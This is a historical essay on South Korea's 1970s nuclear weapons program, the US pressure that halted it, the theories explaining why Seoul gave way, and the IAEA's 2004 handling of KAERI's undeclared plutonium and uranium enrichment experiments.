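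Foreign Minister Park Tong-jin said on 20 February that South Korea did not plan to respond by arming itself with nuclear weapons, according to a chronology kept by the U.S. Pacific Command. A month later General John Vessey, the American commander in South Korea, said publicly that it might do so if it felt its ability to defend itself was in danger. In May South Korean officials and newspapers began to discuss a nuclear option openly. The CIA later judged that the government was trying to reassure its own people and to use the threat of proliferation to make Carter reconsider. Its analysts found no sign of a real debate inside the government about building a bomb.

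In an August 1977 memorandum quoted by Hayes and Moon, CIA analysts predicted that Seoul would read a complete withdrawal of American nuclear weapons as a sign that Washington would not use them in a future war. They thought this would "clearly strengthen" Park's determination to rely on his own forces, and that an open break with Washington over nuclear weapons could lead him to resume the weapons program. The missile engineers received permission to resume work the following month. The timing suggests that the withdrawal plan influenced Park's decision, but no document that Hayes and Moon cite gives his reasons.

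Washington tried to compensate South Korea for the planned withdrawal of American troops. In talks at the Blue House, Defense Secretary Harold Brown offered about $1.9 billion in arms credits and free equipment, larger joint exercises, and a combined American and South Korean command. Park welcomed the offer but wanted all of it in place before the last American troops left. Brown could not promise that, because Congress had to approve the money. Congress was reluctant to help after learning that South Korean agents had been bribing its members, a scandal known as Koreagate.

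Carter slowed the first withdrawal in April 1978, and a new estimate of North Korea's strength then undermined the plan. Wampler (2017) published the Pentagon records in *How Do You Solve a Problem like (South) Korea?*. American intelligence believed that the North's ground forces were about 70 percent stronger than it had thought in 1977. It had raised its count of tanks and assault guns from 1,900 to 2,800 and its count of divisions and brigades from 29 to 37. In February 1979 Carter suspended further withdrawals while his officials studied the figures.

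Carter still would not give up the idea of withdrawing troops. When he met Park in Seoul on 30 June 1979, Park argued at length against any withdrawal. "I can't promise that we will freeze forces levels," Carter told him, according to a transcript reported by The Korea Times (2021). Carter said afterwards that Park's "adamant demand" had taken him aback. But Brown and other officials had already been pressing Carter to trade a slower withdrawal for higher South Korean defence spending. On 20 July the White House suspended further withdrawals of combat forces until 1981. Park agreed to spend more on defence and to take steps towards releasing political prisoners. By Hayes and Moon's count, only about 1,500 troops had left.

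Fear of a South Korean bomb was not the main reason for the reversal. Rich (1982), in *U.S. Ground Force Withdrawal From Korea*, describes from inside the Korea desk how officials worked to overturn Carter's policy. Hayes and Moon argue that these officials had strategic reasons for keeping troops in South Korea whether or not Park wanted a bomb. The papers Wampler collected support this argument, since they are mostly about North Korean strength. If Park was hinting at a bomb to keep American troops, there is little sign that the hints worked.

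### Park's death and the claims about an almost finished bomb

On 26 October 1979 Kim Jae-kyu, the director of the Korean CIA, shot Park dead at a dinner. Many South Koreans have heard the rumour that the American CIA arranged the killing to stop the nuclear program. The rumour relies on Kim's contacts with the agency, which anyone in his job would have had. It also fits badly with the June 1978 study, which did not treat the program as urgent. The American records that Wampler published show officials still trying to work out a day later who had fired the shots. They describe Kim's fear of losing his job and a quarrel over how Park's advisers had handled political unrest.

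South Korean memoirs and press accounts have also claimed that Park was close to having a bomb when he died. This is very hard to reconcile with the lack of plutonium, without which the country was still years from a weapon. Kori-1 had entered commercial service only the year before, so South Korea was just beginning to accumulate spent power-reactor fuel. All of that fuel was under IAEA safeguards, and the country still had no reprocessing plant. The claims could at most be true of the parts that South Korea was free to work on, such as explosives, electronics and the missile. An engineer at the ADD might honestly have remembered his own part as nearly finished.

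### Chun's bargain with Reagan

General Chun Doo-hwan took control of the army in a coup on 12 December 1979. In May 1980 his troops crushed an uprising in Kwangju, and in August he became president. A court sentenced Kim Dae-jung, the best-known opposition leader, to death for supposedly instigating the uprising. Chun badly needed the United States to accept him as a legitimate ruler. After Ronald Reagan won the American election in November, Chun began asking for an invitation to the White House.

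Richard Allen, Reagan's incoming national security adviser, used the request to save Kim's life. According to the National Security Archive, he and one of Chun's generals agreed in early January 1981 that Chun would spare Kim and Reagan would receive Chun. Both sides kept the agreement, and Chun came to Washington at the beginning of February.

The Diplomat describes a second bargain, in which Reagan promised to maintain American troop levels and Chun in return redirected nuclear research to civilian purposes. The declassified papers from the visit cover both subjects but do not show that one was given in exchange for the other. Reagan told Chun that he would not withdraw any forces from South Korea and promised to work for more military aid. His talking paper listed non-proliferation as a subject to raise with Chun, with a note that Washington already had "clear understandings with President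 Park" on it. The Reagan administration thus saw itself as holding Chun to a commitment that Park had made.

Secretary of State Alexander Haig came closest to linking the two. On 1 February he told the South Korean foreign minister, Lho Shin-yong, that the United States would maintain and improve its forces in South Korea, including the nuclear weapons there, but that Seoul had to understand the importance of continued cooperation on non-proliferation. Lho had told Ambassador Sneider in 1975 that cancelling the French plant was impossible. The next day Haig assured Chun that South Korea could count on American supplies and technology for its nuclear power stations, and thanked him for adhering to a non-proliferation policy.

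The two governments may have made a more explicit deal. Haig had apparently raised non-proliferation with Chun on the drive from the airport, and *Secretary Haig's Memo on Korea* (Allen, 1981) forwarded his memorandum on their conversation to Reagan as a top secret attachment. But Chun did not need an explicit deal to see what Washington wanted. Reagan had just given him the recognition he was seeking and had removed the strongest argument for a South Korean bomb by lifting the threat of troop withdrawal.

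Hayes and Moon write that in 1981 Chun shrank KAERI and scrapped what remained of the weapons and missile programs. They cite no government order or other document from the time to support this. KAERI became the Korea Advanced Energy Research Institute, a name without the word "atomic", and regained its old name in 1989. Hayes and Moon describe the first change as a renaming in one place and as absorption into a new body in another.

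If the CIA was right about 1978, Chun had little nuclear weapons work left to stop, and the missile program was the larger loss. But the missile engineers' experience and the facilities they had built supported South Korean missile development for decades. The nuclear scientists also remained somewhat curious about the forbidden part of the fuel cycle. In 1982 a group at KAERI separated a very small amount of plutonium, and South Korea did not disclose the work until 2004.

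## Why South Korea gave way

In January 1976 South Korea cancelled the French reprocessing plant, after twice refusing to do so the previous autumn, and in December Park suspended the weapons program. An explanation should account for the timing of both decisions and for what happened in 1977 and 1978, when Jimmy Carter's plan to withdraw American troops gave Park a strong reason to start again, yet he seems to have let only the missile work resume.

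### The threat of sanctions

Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, has argued that American sanctions slow the spread of nuclear weapons, although in his 2018 book *Stopping the Bomb* he found that they ended a weapons program already under way in only three of 22 cases, or about 14 percent. Matthew Fuhrmann cites this count in Saunders, Coe and colleagues' *Roundtable XI-9* (2019), in which four scholars review the book and Miller replies.

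Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, attributes the low rate to a selection effect. Leaders who depend on the United States and expect sanctions never start a weapons program, so Washington ends up imposing sanctions mostly on governments that do not depend on it. Fuhrmann compares this to speeding fines, which deter many drivers who never get a ticket.

Nicholas Miller of Brown University argues that countries that depended on the United States through trade, aid and the American troops they hosted became less likely to start nuclear weapons programs once the threat of American sanctions was credible. That happened in the later 1970s, when Congress wrote the threat into law and Washington began to carry it out regularly. According to Miller, nearly a dozen countries began programs between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since. He tested his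 argument using a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of American sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan.

South Korea started a program and then stopped under pressure, so it does not illustrate this main result. Miller addresses such cases separately in his doctoral thesis (2014), where he argues that a threat can halt a program already under way if the country depends on the United States and had underestimated the likelihood of sanctions. This describes Park's government well. His staff had looked at Israel and concluded that Washington would object for a while and then tolerate a South Korean bomb.

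If Miller is right, Seoul should have held out until it believed the threat. The dates fit, since Seoul refused twice while the warnings were only about what Congress might do to the Kori-2 credits. It began asking about terms in December, within about a week of the tougher approach. In that approach, the administration planned to say that it would withdraw its own request for the credits. But Miller dates the credible general threat to 1976 and after, so it cannot have moved Seoul in January of that year, when Seoul was responding to a private threat against a particular loan.

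The reviewers raised several problems with Miller's evidence. Julia Macdonald pointed out that he often judges whether a government believed a threat by whether it complied, although it might comply or refuse for other reasons. Miller agreed that he needed more evidence from inside these governments, and said closed archives and language barriers had limited him. South Korean foreign ministry files partly fill this gap. According to these files, the cancellation was due to American opposition, but they also show officials worrying about France's approval.

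Fuhrmann asked whether the NPT, in force since 1970, deserved some of the credit Miller gives sanctions. Miller replied that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all began programs between 1970 and 1976, and that dependence on Washington still mattered in his statistical analysis after he controlled for treaty membership. South Korea's behaviour supports Miller, since it ratified the treaty in April 1975 but kept trying to buy the plant for another nine months.

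Jayita Sarkar doubted that American policy was as consistent or as powerful as Miller suggested. Carter granted waivers so that India could keep receiving nuclear fuel. Washington's economic position was also weakening in the 1970s, and it needed its allies' help to manage the world economy. Miller conceded the exceptions but pointed to South Korea and Taiwan as evidence that the United States could still coerce allies. Sarkar's economic argument concerns Western Europe and Japan and is much weaker for South Korea, which was asking Washington for loans.

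### What kind of dependence mattered

South Korea depended on the United States for both its defence and its reactors. In *Atomic Assurance*, Lanoszka (2018) argues that allies judge a security guarantee largely by the troops stationed on their soil, and that a large withdrawal can push them towards a bomb. A threat to remove more troops would then deepen the fear that started the program. He concludes that a patron's best leverage over an ally is its economic and technological power, provided that the ally relies on it for those things.

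Gene Gerzhoy, whose main case is West Germany, argues instead that American threats to abandon allies did restrain them. The documents from 1975 support Lanoszka, because the definite penalties in them all involved money and nuclear technology. Vaguer warnings may have made South Korean leaders fear for the alliance, but Washington got the cancellation without threatening to end the alliance.

The common belief that it did make such a threat formed before the documentary evidence was published. Kwanghoon Han's *The Failed Plan* (2023) traces the belief to studies from 1988, 1998 and 2001 that relied on newspapers, interviews and other secondary sources. Hersman and Peters also write in *Nuclear U-Turns* (2006) that Kissinger's pressure included a threat to withdraw all American forces, but they were writing before Burr published his collection. Nothing in the documents described earlier supports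 the claim.

South Korea's nuclear power program gave the United States leverage. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Miller accepts that power reactors give a country useful skills and material. But they also attract inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies, and they give the country something to lose, since most reactors depend on imported fuel and equipment. He found that between 1954 and 2000, countries with a working power reactor had a 0.17 percent chance of starting a weapons program in any year, compared with 0.25 percent for countries without one.

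These percentages rest on very few cases. Miller had 592 yearly observations of countries with working reactors, so 0.17 percent of them is a single new weapons program. When he also counted reactors under construction, the result reversed, to 0.51 percent with a reactor and 0.20 percent without. But most of that difference disappeared once he accounted for the countries' wealth and industry. The figures mainly show that power reactors do not make a weapons program much more likely. The dispute over Kori-2 is better evidence of how reactors give a supplier leverage.

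South Korea's dependence on the United States made the American threat painful, but it cannot by itself explain the timing. South Korea was just as dependent in September 1975, when it refused, as in January 1976, when it agreed, so something else must have changed in between.

### Suppliers, troops and Park's death

One change was that the suppliers became more reluctant. Kwanghoon Han argues that Washington succeeded by first winning over Canada and France and then promising Seoul help with nuclear energy that would not let it build weapons. If he is right, South Korea should have given way once the suppliers pulled back and it had an alternative. The dates also fit this explanation, because Giscard's delay and the approaching deadline for the Canadian reactor deal both worried Seoul in the weeks before it cancelled.

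The promised American help explains the timing of South Korea's decision less well than the pressure does. The Americans had offered some help in August without effect, and in January Sneider refused to discuss details until Seoul cancelled, so South Korea accepted a promise that was still vague. South Korean officials had asked about the help repeatedly, so the promise probably made the decision easier to defend within the government, but it is unlikely to have been enough without the pressure.

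Supplier denial also helps explain why the program did not revive under Carter. Park had more reason to want a bomb in 1977 than in 1976, but nobody would sell him a reprocessing plant. The loss of the French plant probably also contributed to the suspension in December 1976, alongside the causes the CIA identified, because warhead designers could do little without any prospect of plutonium.

The effect of denial is hard to separate from that of American pressure, because Washington had asked both suppliers to help. Macdonald raised a similar problem about the 1970s in general, when exporters were agreeing on common rules just as Congress was passing sanctions laws. Miller answered that export controls should have restrained countries of every alignment, yet only countries close to the United States stopped starting programs. Miller's argument is a good one about who starts a program, but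 it does not settle why Seoul gave up this purchase. Seoul risked losing the credits if it kept the French contract, and Giscard's delay made it less likely that South Korea would get a plant.

Choi puts more weight on American promises of military support. Han objects that studies of this kind show only that the promises and the abandonment came close together in time. The order of events is also a problem for Choi's explanation, because Schlesinger had already reassured Park about troops in August 1975, before both of Seoul's refusals. If that reassurance had been decisive, Seoul's first answer should have been softer.

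This explanation fits the Carter years better. If Park's interest in a bomb depended on American troops, Carter's withdrawal plan should have revived it, and Park did let the missile engineers resume work in September 1977. Hersman and Peters write that South Korea also restarted weapons design and worked on its own reprocessing and enrichment until Carter backed away from the plan in 1978. But the CIA's June 1978 study, which is better evidence, found no weapons design and only a possible hint of work on enrichment. Troop levels seem to have affected Park's desire for a nuclear option more than his ability to pursue it.

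A change of leader is the weakest explanation. Park had suspended the program almost three years before his death in October 1979. Hersman and Peters do not claim that his death ended it either, since in their account a small design staff and some experiments continued until 1982. They describe South Korea's retreat as mainly a change of intent, in contrast to Taiwan, where Washington took away actual capabilities. That overstates how much Park changed his mind. The CIA thought he still wanted to keep his options open, and South Korea had few capabilities for Washington to remove because it had never received the plant.

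Lee and Alexandrova's *Nuclear Alliance Restraint* (2025) offers a broader theory based on 14 historical episodes. They find that a patron succeeds when the world has two superpowers and the ally is far away, and often fails when there is only one superpower or the ally is close by. South Korea in the 1970s fits this pattern, but both conditions held throughout the decade, so they cannot explain the change between October and January.

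The dates best fit the explanation that South Korea gave way because of both the threat to the credits and the suppliers' retreat. Both became serious for Seoul within about six weeks, so the record cannot show whether either would have been enough alone.

### Why Washington coerced some allies and not others

The United States could have accepted a South Korean reprocessing plant, as some American officials suggested. It has treated other allies' nuclear programs more gently. In *Defending Frenemies* (2019), Taliaferro compares American policy towards South Korea, Taiwan, Israel and Pakistan from Kennedy to the first President Bush. He argues that presidents chose between pressure and accommodation based on the threats they saw to American interests in each ally's region and how easily they could win Congress's support.

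In the Middle East and South Asia, Washington's main aim was to contain Soviet influence. In East Asia, as Taliaferro describes it, it wanted to enlist China as an "ally of convenience" against the Soviet Union. A South Korean or Taiwanese bomb could have upset that effort.

Congress made South Korea easier to pressure because it was already holding up the Kori-2 credits. The end of the Vietnam War probably mattered too, because Washington no longer needed South Korean soldiers there. Lanoszka adds that because South Korea's program was at such an early stage, it made an "easy target" when the United States wanted to show that it was serious about non-proliferation. Iklé had made a similar calculation.

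Taiwan had a more advanced program and faced similar pressure. Hersman and Peters date its weapons project to about 1967, three years after China's first nuclear test. In 1973 Taiwan began operating a heavy-water reactor of the type that produced the plutonium for India's bomb. Washington threatened to cut off Taiwan's reactor fuel and hinted that it might weaken the security guarantee and freeze arms sales. It then made Taiwan dismantle its reprocessing facilities and return plutonium of American origin.

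In 1979 the United States ended its defence treaty with Taiwan, and in 1987 Taiwan briefly tried again to develop nuclear weapons. American intelligence found the new work quickly, and Taiwan gave it up in 1988 after President Chiang Ching-kuo died. So Washington could still stop an ally it had no treaty obligation to defend, but it had to keep watching. Taiwan's renewed attempt also supports Lanoszka's view that discouraging interest in a bomb is easier than eliminating it later.

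American policy toward Pakistan changed when the United States needed the country's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. The United States had opposed Pakistan's purchase of a French reprocessing plant and imposed sanctions in 1977 and 1978, which failed to stop the weapons program. After the Soviet invasion in December 1979, Carter and then Reagan played down the program, and Washington gave Pakistan military aid while the nuclear work went on. By then Pakistan had good reason to doubt that the United States would make it choose between the aid and nuclear weapons.

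Israel was harder to stop because the United States learned of its program late. With French help, Israel secretly began building a reactor and a reprocessing plant in the late 1950s. It had no nuclear power program to attract attention or to need fuel and loans that Washington could withhold. American intelligence found out only after a few years and then tended to underestimate Israel's progress. Washington opposed the program at first but later tolerated an arsenal that Israel did not test or announce. Miller thinks the secrecy helped, because an undeclared bomb puts less pressure on neighbouring countries to build their own.

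Washington mostly bargained with West Germany. In the early 1960s it proposed a NATO nuclear force with European allies, keeping an American veto over its use. Dropping that proposal after China's 1964 nuclear test made it easier to reach agreement with the Soviet Union on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Gerzhoy credits threats of abandonment for West Germany's restraint, while Lanoszka stresses how much difficulty Washington had in securing it. West Germany did not build a bomb, but it acquired both enrichment and reprocessing. The United States accepted this latent ability to make nuclear weapons, but refused to allow South Korea even a small reprocessing plant.

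These cases suggest that Washington presses an ally to end its program when it fears the program's regional effects and does not urgently need the ally for something else. It bargains when the ally is strong enough to resist, and it may tolerate the program when the ally is useful in a more important conflict or when the weapons already exist. The cases are few and differ in many ways, so this is a pattern to look for rather than a rule.

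### Whether democracy raises the cost

South Korea was a dictatorship in 1975 and is now a democracy. Kelly (2025) argues in *Liberal Norms or Coercive Counterproliferation* that this change would make coercion more damaging to Washington today. The United States claims to lead a community of democracies whose members do not threaten one another. Coercing South Korea would weaken that claim, and other allies would notice. A resentful ally could also restrict access to bases, refuse to join American efforts against China, or withdraw from technology cooperation.

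Kelly expects each side to begin such a dispute by trying to persuade the other in terms a democracy can accept. If persuasion fails, Washington must choose between coercion, which violates its principles, and accommodation, which damages its interest in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. He points out that Washington has accommodated Britain, France, Israel and India, and concludes that accommodating South Korea is a real possibility.

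His examples do not show that democracy was the reason. France did not depend on American technology for its bomb, and Washington valued India as a partner against China. West Germany was a democracy, yet Kelly lists it among the partners that the United States tried to coerce. There is still reason to think he is right about the costs, because an elected president would find it harder to retreat quietly. In 1975 American officials took care to let Park reverse himself without a public defeat, and he did not have to defend the decision in a free election.

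In *The End of Inhibition* (2023), Anderson, Bell and Tretter argue that American leverage has also weakened for reasons unrelated to democracy. The United States supplied only four of the 33 foreign-built power reactors begun since 2000, while Russia and China supplied 19. In 2014 Washington wanted Vietnam to make a binding promise not to enrich uranium, but had to settle for a non-binding statement because Japan and Russia were willing to sell reactors with fewer conditions. Anderson and colleagues expect the United States to have to "pay more" for its allies' restraint.

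### The conditions for successful pressure

Six conditions were present in South Korea. A single case cannot show that all of them are necessary, but the other cases suggest what can happen when one is missing. "Success" here means that the ally gave up the capability its patron most objected to, even if it still wanted it.

- **The program depended on a purchase that outsiders could block.** South Korea could not yet build a reprocessing plant and had to buy one from a small number of sellers. Pressure is harder to apply when a country can make the critical equipment itself. Miller cites research suggesting that a country with fairly modest skills could build gas centrifuges for enrichment, and that most countries that developed them on their own did so undetected.
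- **The patron found out early.** American officials noticed the program in 1974, when South Korea had no separated plutonium and only a tiny warhead team. By the time the United States organised international action against North Korea in 1992, the IAEA thought that country had probably already produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs.
- **The ally depended on the patron for something the patron could afford to withhold.** Washington could refuse the Kori-2 credits without weakening South Korea's defences. Withdrawing troops would have hurt more, but it would also have strengthened Park's reason for wanting a bomb.
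- **Other suppliers cooperated.** France delayed its approval and Canada used its reactor sale as leverage, each partly for its own reasons. If either had been willing to sell South Korea reactors and reprocessing without conditions, the American threat would have lost much of its force.
- **The ally believed the threat.** It was specific, the administration was ready to carry it out, and Congress was already holding up the money. Pakistan had less to fear after 1979, because Washington needed its help.
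- **The patron had something to offer.** The promised help with reactor fuel and training served the plant's stated civilian purpose without giving South Korea plutonium. Andrew Coe, another of Miller's reviewers, argues that inducements work like sanctions in reverse, so they must be valuable and must depend on the ally's restraint. In his view they failed with France and Pakistan because both expected to receive them anyway. Miller (2019) adds that relief from sanctions should be prompt and meaningful, and suggests that government export credits could help.

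## The undeclared experiments disclosed in 2004

Washington had kept South Korea from buying a reprocessing plant, but South Korean scientists could still study reprocessing and enrichment in their own laboratories. In 2004 Seoul admitted that scientists at KAERI, its civilian nuclear research institute, had separated plutonium in 1982 and enriched uranium in 2000, both in tiny amounts, without telling the IAEA. The fullest account is the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), which Director General Mohamed ElBaradei sent to the Board of Governors on 11 November.

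### Enriching uranium with lasers

KAERI's scientists used a method called atomic vapour laser isotope separation, which works because uranium-235 absorbs light at very slightly different wavelengths from uranium-238. Operators heat uranium metal until some of it vaporises, then shine lasers tuned to uranium-235 through the vapour. Atoms that absorb enough of the light lose an electron and become charged, so a charged plate can collect them while most of the uranium-238 passes by. In principle, the laser method can raise the uranium-235 share a great deal in one pass, whereas a diffusion plant raises it only slightly at each of many stages.

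In 2000, KAERI's scientists in Daejeon tried this on 3.5 kilograms of natural uranium metal. They collected 200 milligrams of enriched uranium, averaging 10.2 percent uranium-235 and peaking at 77 percent. Seoul declared that three experiments took place in January and February, while the IAEA dated the work to January, February and May. The IAEA's first samples and its computer model of the equipment were consistent with the enrichment levels Seoul had declared.

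The peak enrichment level of 77 percent got most of the attention. Kerr, in *IAEA Probes Seoul's Nuclear Program*, calls that theoretically sufficient for a weapon, though weapon designers prefer about 90 percent. But at the average enrichment level, the 200 milligrams contained only about 20 milligrams of uranium-235. KAERI would have had to repeat the work about 1.2 million times to collect 25 kilograms, the IAEA's "significant quantity", and most of the product would still have been too dilute for a bomb.

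The scientists' experience mattered more than the uranium. *The South Korean Laser Isotope Separation Experience* (Gorwitz, 2004) surveys years of openly published South Korean research, most of it on separating isotopes of other metals for industry, medicine and reactors. It quotes the laser specialist Jeffrey Eerkens, who thought anyone able to enrich ytterbium could enrich a little uranium with the same equipment by changing the frequency of the light. Russian and American researchers had helped the South Koreans. In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, partly funded laser research at the University of New Mexico by a scientist who then returned to KAERI.

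In 1978 the CIA wondered whether South Korea's laser purchases were the start of an enrichment program. Gorwitz found that the mid-1970s laser research dealt with light elements, and Seoul told the IAEA that its laser measurements on uranium began only in 1990. The CIA had probably noticed real isotope separation research, but KAERI did not apply it to uranium until long afterward.

Gorwitz thought South Korea had the engineers to build a large laser enrichment plant. Kang, Suzuki and Hayes point out in *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures* (2004) that making bomb material would have required much larger equipment than KAERI had. The experiments brought South Korea closer to such a plant, but there is no sign that anyone had started to build one.

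### Where the uranium metal came from

South Korea had also made the metal for the laser experiments without telling the IAEA. In the 1980s two laboratories produced about 154 kilograms of natural uranium metal. According to Seoul, the part that KAERI used came from imported phosphate ore that a chemical plant in Ulsan had processed. Phosphate ore often contains a little uranium.

The 154 kilograms of uranium was the largest quantity in the case but still small for a weapons program. It contained about 1.1 kilograms of uranium-235, less than a twentieth of a significant quantity even if a plant could have extracted all of it.

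Secret production of uranium metal worried some specialists because bomb parts are made of metal. David Albright, a former IAEA inspector, told the Washington Post that "you have to worry" whenever a country makes uranium metal in secret (Linzer, 2004, *S. Korea Nuclear Project Detailed*). But 133 kilograms of the metal were still in storage in 2004, which suggests that nobody had been in a hurry to use it.

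Seoul said a third and larger laboratory had made only depleted uranium metal, which contains less uranium-235 than natural uranium. The Pulitzer Center lists work on depleted uranium weapons from 1983 to 1987 among South Korea's disclosed activities. These weapons use the metal for its density and are not nuclear.

Inspectors could not confirm how much metal the laboratories had produced, because South Korea had dismantled all three in 1994. They also found depleted uranium in material that Seoul said came from a former coal mine at Goesan. Mined uranium should have been natural, and in November the IAEA was still examining Seoul's explanation.

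### Plutonium and chemical enrichment

The plutonium experiment began in July 1981, when KAERI put an assembly of five fuel pins into its 2-megawatt research reactor in Seoul. The pins contained about 2.5 kilograms of depleted uranium. The scientists irradiated them for 82 days, then dissolved the fuel in April and May 1982 and reprocessed part of the solution. Five years earlier, the government had told its nuclear fuel institute not to reprocess.

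Seoul reported that the irradiated fuel had contained 0.7 grams of plutonium. The IAEA thought this was about right and calculated that some 98 percent of it was plutonium-239, because the fuel had been in the reactor so briefly. The scientists recovered much less. They did not measure the plutonium in their final solution, but Seoul expected it to be under 40 milligrams. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA: Seoul's Nuclear Sins in Past* gives 0.7 grams as the amount separated, but that was Seoul's figure for the amount in the fuel.

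KAERI's records for inspectors were wrong. South Korea had properly reported putting the fuel assembly in the reactor, but its inventory for 31 May 1982 still listed the assembly there after the scientists had dissolved it. In September 1983 it wrote off the assembly as discarded fuel that had never been irradiated. The science ministry later blamed an error in the report. Two wrong entries in a row, both hiding the same experiment, are harder to explain as a mistake than one would be.

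KAERI had also tried to enrich uranium chemically between 1979 and 1981. The two isotopes behave slightly differently in some chemical reactions, so a solution that passes through a column of suitable material can come out a little richer in uranium-235. The scientists hoped to show that this method could produce uranium enriched to 3 percent for power reactors. They started with 700 grams of uranium oxide powder and reached 0.72 percent, barely above the natural level. South Korea did not report this use of the powder either.

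| Work | Bomb-relevant content | Share of a significant quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical enrichment, 1979–1981 | Less than 5 grams of uranium-235 in all the starting powder | Less than 1 part in 5,000 |
| Plutonium in the irradiated fuel, 1981 | 0.7 grams | About 1 part in 11,000 |
| Plutonium in the final solution, 1982 | Under 40 milligrams | Less than 1 part in 200,000 |
| Natural uranium metal, 1980s | About 1.1 kilograms of uranium-235, not enriched | About 1 part in 23 |
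| Laser enrichment, 2000 | About 20 milligrams of uranium-235 | About 1 part in 1.2 million |

### How the work came to light

The IAEA found the first evidence of the plutonium experiment through its own sampling. In November 1997 it detected two particles of irradiated uranium with plutonium in samples from the shielded cells beside the Seoul reactor. Sampling of this kind was fairly new, so the IAEA treated the result cautiously. When it raised the matter in December 1999, South Korea did not acknowledge separating any plutonium. A second set of samples confirmed the finding in October 2003. The IAEA asked for an explanation that December, and South Korea admitted the experiment in a letter dated 31 March 2004.

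The IAEA had also asked to visit KAERI's laser centre in December 2002 and April 2003, and South Korea refused both times. Diplomats told Linzer that Seoul had already turned away inspectors in 2001. A South Korean embassy official told Kerr that his country did not have to allow the visits because its Additional Protocol was not yet in force.

That changed when the Additional Protocol, which South Korea had signed in 1999, took effect on 19 February 2004. Seoul then had 180 days to submit a wider declaration of its nuclear research. Inspectors visited the laser centre in March, but South Korea would not let them take samples until it had submitted its declaration. It also continued to deny that the laser program had used any nuclear material.

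Kang and colleagues write that KAERI feared sampling would expose the uranium work and confessed to the science ministry in late June. The government told the IAEA on 23 August. After a leak in Washington, it made the experiment public on 2 September. A Western diplomat told the Los Angeles Times (2004) that the South Koreans "probably realized they had to come forward" before inspectors found the evidence.

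Seoul therefore deserves only partial credit for volunteering the information. It declared the laser enrichment before inspectors could prove it, but the IAEA had to ask about the plutonium and the chemical enrichment. The August declaration omitted some of the uranium metal production, which emerged only through inspections. The IAEA reported that South Korea cooperated actively after August, giving inspectors access to sites, equipment and scientists.

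### Whether the government knew

South Korea told the IAEA that its scientists had done all of this without the government's knowledge or permission. KAERI's president, Chang In-soon, said they had enriched a speck of uranium "to satisfy their curiosity" (Brooke, 2004, *History Of South Korea's Atom Bomb Program Discussed*). On 18 September the government announced four principles for peaceful nuclear energy, including greater openness.

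Some diplomats doubted this account. One told the Arms Control Association that higher officials probably knew, because the laser work involved 14 government scientists and expensive equipment, and South Korea had tried to deceive the IAEA before. The IAEA also counted at least ten related experiments between 1993 and 2000, including tests of how uranium evaporates and absorbs light, so the enrichment was not done on impulse.

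On 8 September, Chang told the Washington Post that none of the uranium had been enriched much above the 10 percent average, although his government had reported the 77 percent peak to the IAEA two weeks earlier.

The South Korean government later said that KAERI's president had authorised the uranium experiments without approval from anyone above him, and that it had known nothing about them. Because KAERI was a government laboratory, that second claim makes sense only if "government" means the ministries and the office of South Korea's president.

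Some evidence supports that narrower claim. Kang and colleagues write that KAERI did not inform the science ministry, and they do not think the government was seeking bomb material. Goldschmidt, a former head of IAEA safeguards, writes in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* that he found no sign of military involvement. That sets the experiments apart from Park's program. KAERI's scientists had plausible reasons of their own to use their lasers on uranium, but the records of the 1982 experiment are missing, so it is impossible to be sure what the group that ran it intended.

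### Why the Board made no finding of non-compliance

The NPT did not forbid the experiments themselves. ElBaradei called them "legal" in October 2004 but said that South Korea should have reported them (Gross, 2005, *South Korea Confronts U.S. HardLiners on North Korea*). In a separate agreement in the early 1990s, South Korea and North Korea had promised not to have enrichment or reprocessing facilities. The IAEA did not judge South Korea's compliance with that agreement.

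ElBaradei listed four things South Korea had failed to report: the uranium used in the enrichment work, the production of uranium metal, the dissolved fuel and its plutonium, and the design information for the facilities. Wolfsthal (2004), in *Seoul Should Not Fear the United Nations Security Council*, argued that these were violations whether or not the president's office had approved the work, because the duty to report belonged to the state.

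Under the IAEA's statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the director general, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board finds a state in non-compliance, it must call on the state to remedy it and must report the case to the UN Security Council. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (Goldschmidt, 2009) notes that the Board may decline to make a formal finding if it thinks the circumstances do not warrant one. The Board could therefore avoid referring South Korea to the Security Council by declining to make a finding.

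Seoul lobbied hard for that outcome. Its vice foreign minister, Choi Young-jin, prepared a speech for the Board calling South Korea's record "exemplary beyond any doubt", according to China Daily (2004). On 26 November the Board adopted no resolution. According to the chairman's conclusion (IAEA, 2004), members shared ElBaradei's "serious concern" but noted that the quantities were not significant and that the experiments did not appear to have continued. They welcomed Seoul's cooperation and corrections, and said the case showed how useful the Additional Protocol was.

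Goldschmidt accepts that these considerations counted, along with Seoul's decision to come forward, but he thinks politics played a dominant role. The Board had not yet found Iran in non-compliance for much more serious violations. South Korea was also taking part in the Six-Party Talks on North Korea's nuclear program, and a referral would have been embarrassing. North Korea was already refusing to discuss its own program until the South's was fully investigated.

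Goldschmidt thought South Korea was clearly in non-compliance because it had used undeclared material in sensitive work over many years and had at first appeared to conceal it. ElBaradei had written of South Korea's "failure to report", while his reports on Iran and Libya described a "breach" of the obligation to comply. Goldschmidt did not think the difference in wording changed the legal position.

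The Board could have found South Korea in non-compliance but reported the case to the Security Council "for information purposes only", as it had done with Libya in March 2004, when it also praised Libya for giving up its weapons program. Wolfsthal wanted something similar for Seoul, partly to show North Korea that a country could admit violations without being punished. In 2005 the Board again made no finding of non-compliance after ElBaradei reported failures by Egypt, and Goldschmidt thinks the South Korean case probably influenced that decision.

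### Washington's response and the comparison with Iran

American officials responded much more gently than they had in 1975. Richard Boucher, the State Department spokesman, said that the enrichment "should not have occurred" but praised Seoul's cooperation. A week later he said Washington did not regard the experiments as nuclear weapons activities. In October, during the investigation, the United States agreed to South Korea's request to slow the withdrawal of 12,500 American troops. Gross describes both the experiments and the troop decision but does not suggest that Washington connected them.

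Washington showed restraint partly because KAERI had already dismantled the equipment, leaving little to stop. But American officials were also trying to bring Iran before the Security Council, and treating an ally too leniently would weaken their case. John Bolton, the under secretary of state for arms control, promised not to "allow a double standard". Wolfsthal believed Bolton and other hardliners wanted South Korea referred mainly as a precedent for Iran.

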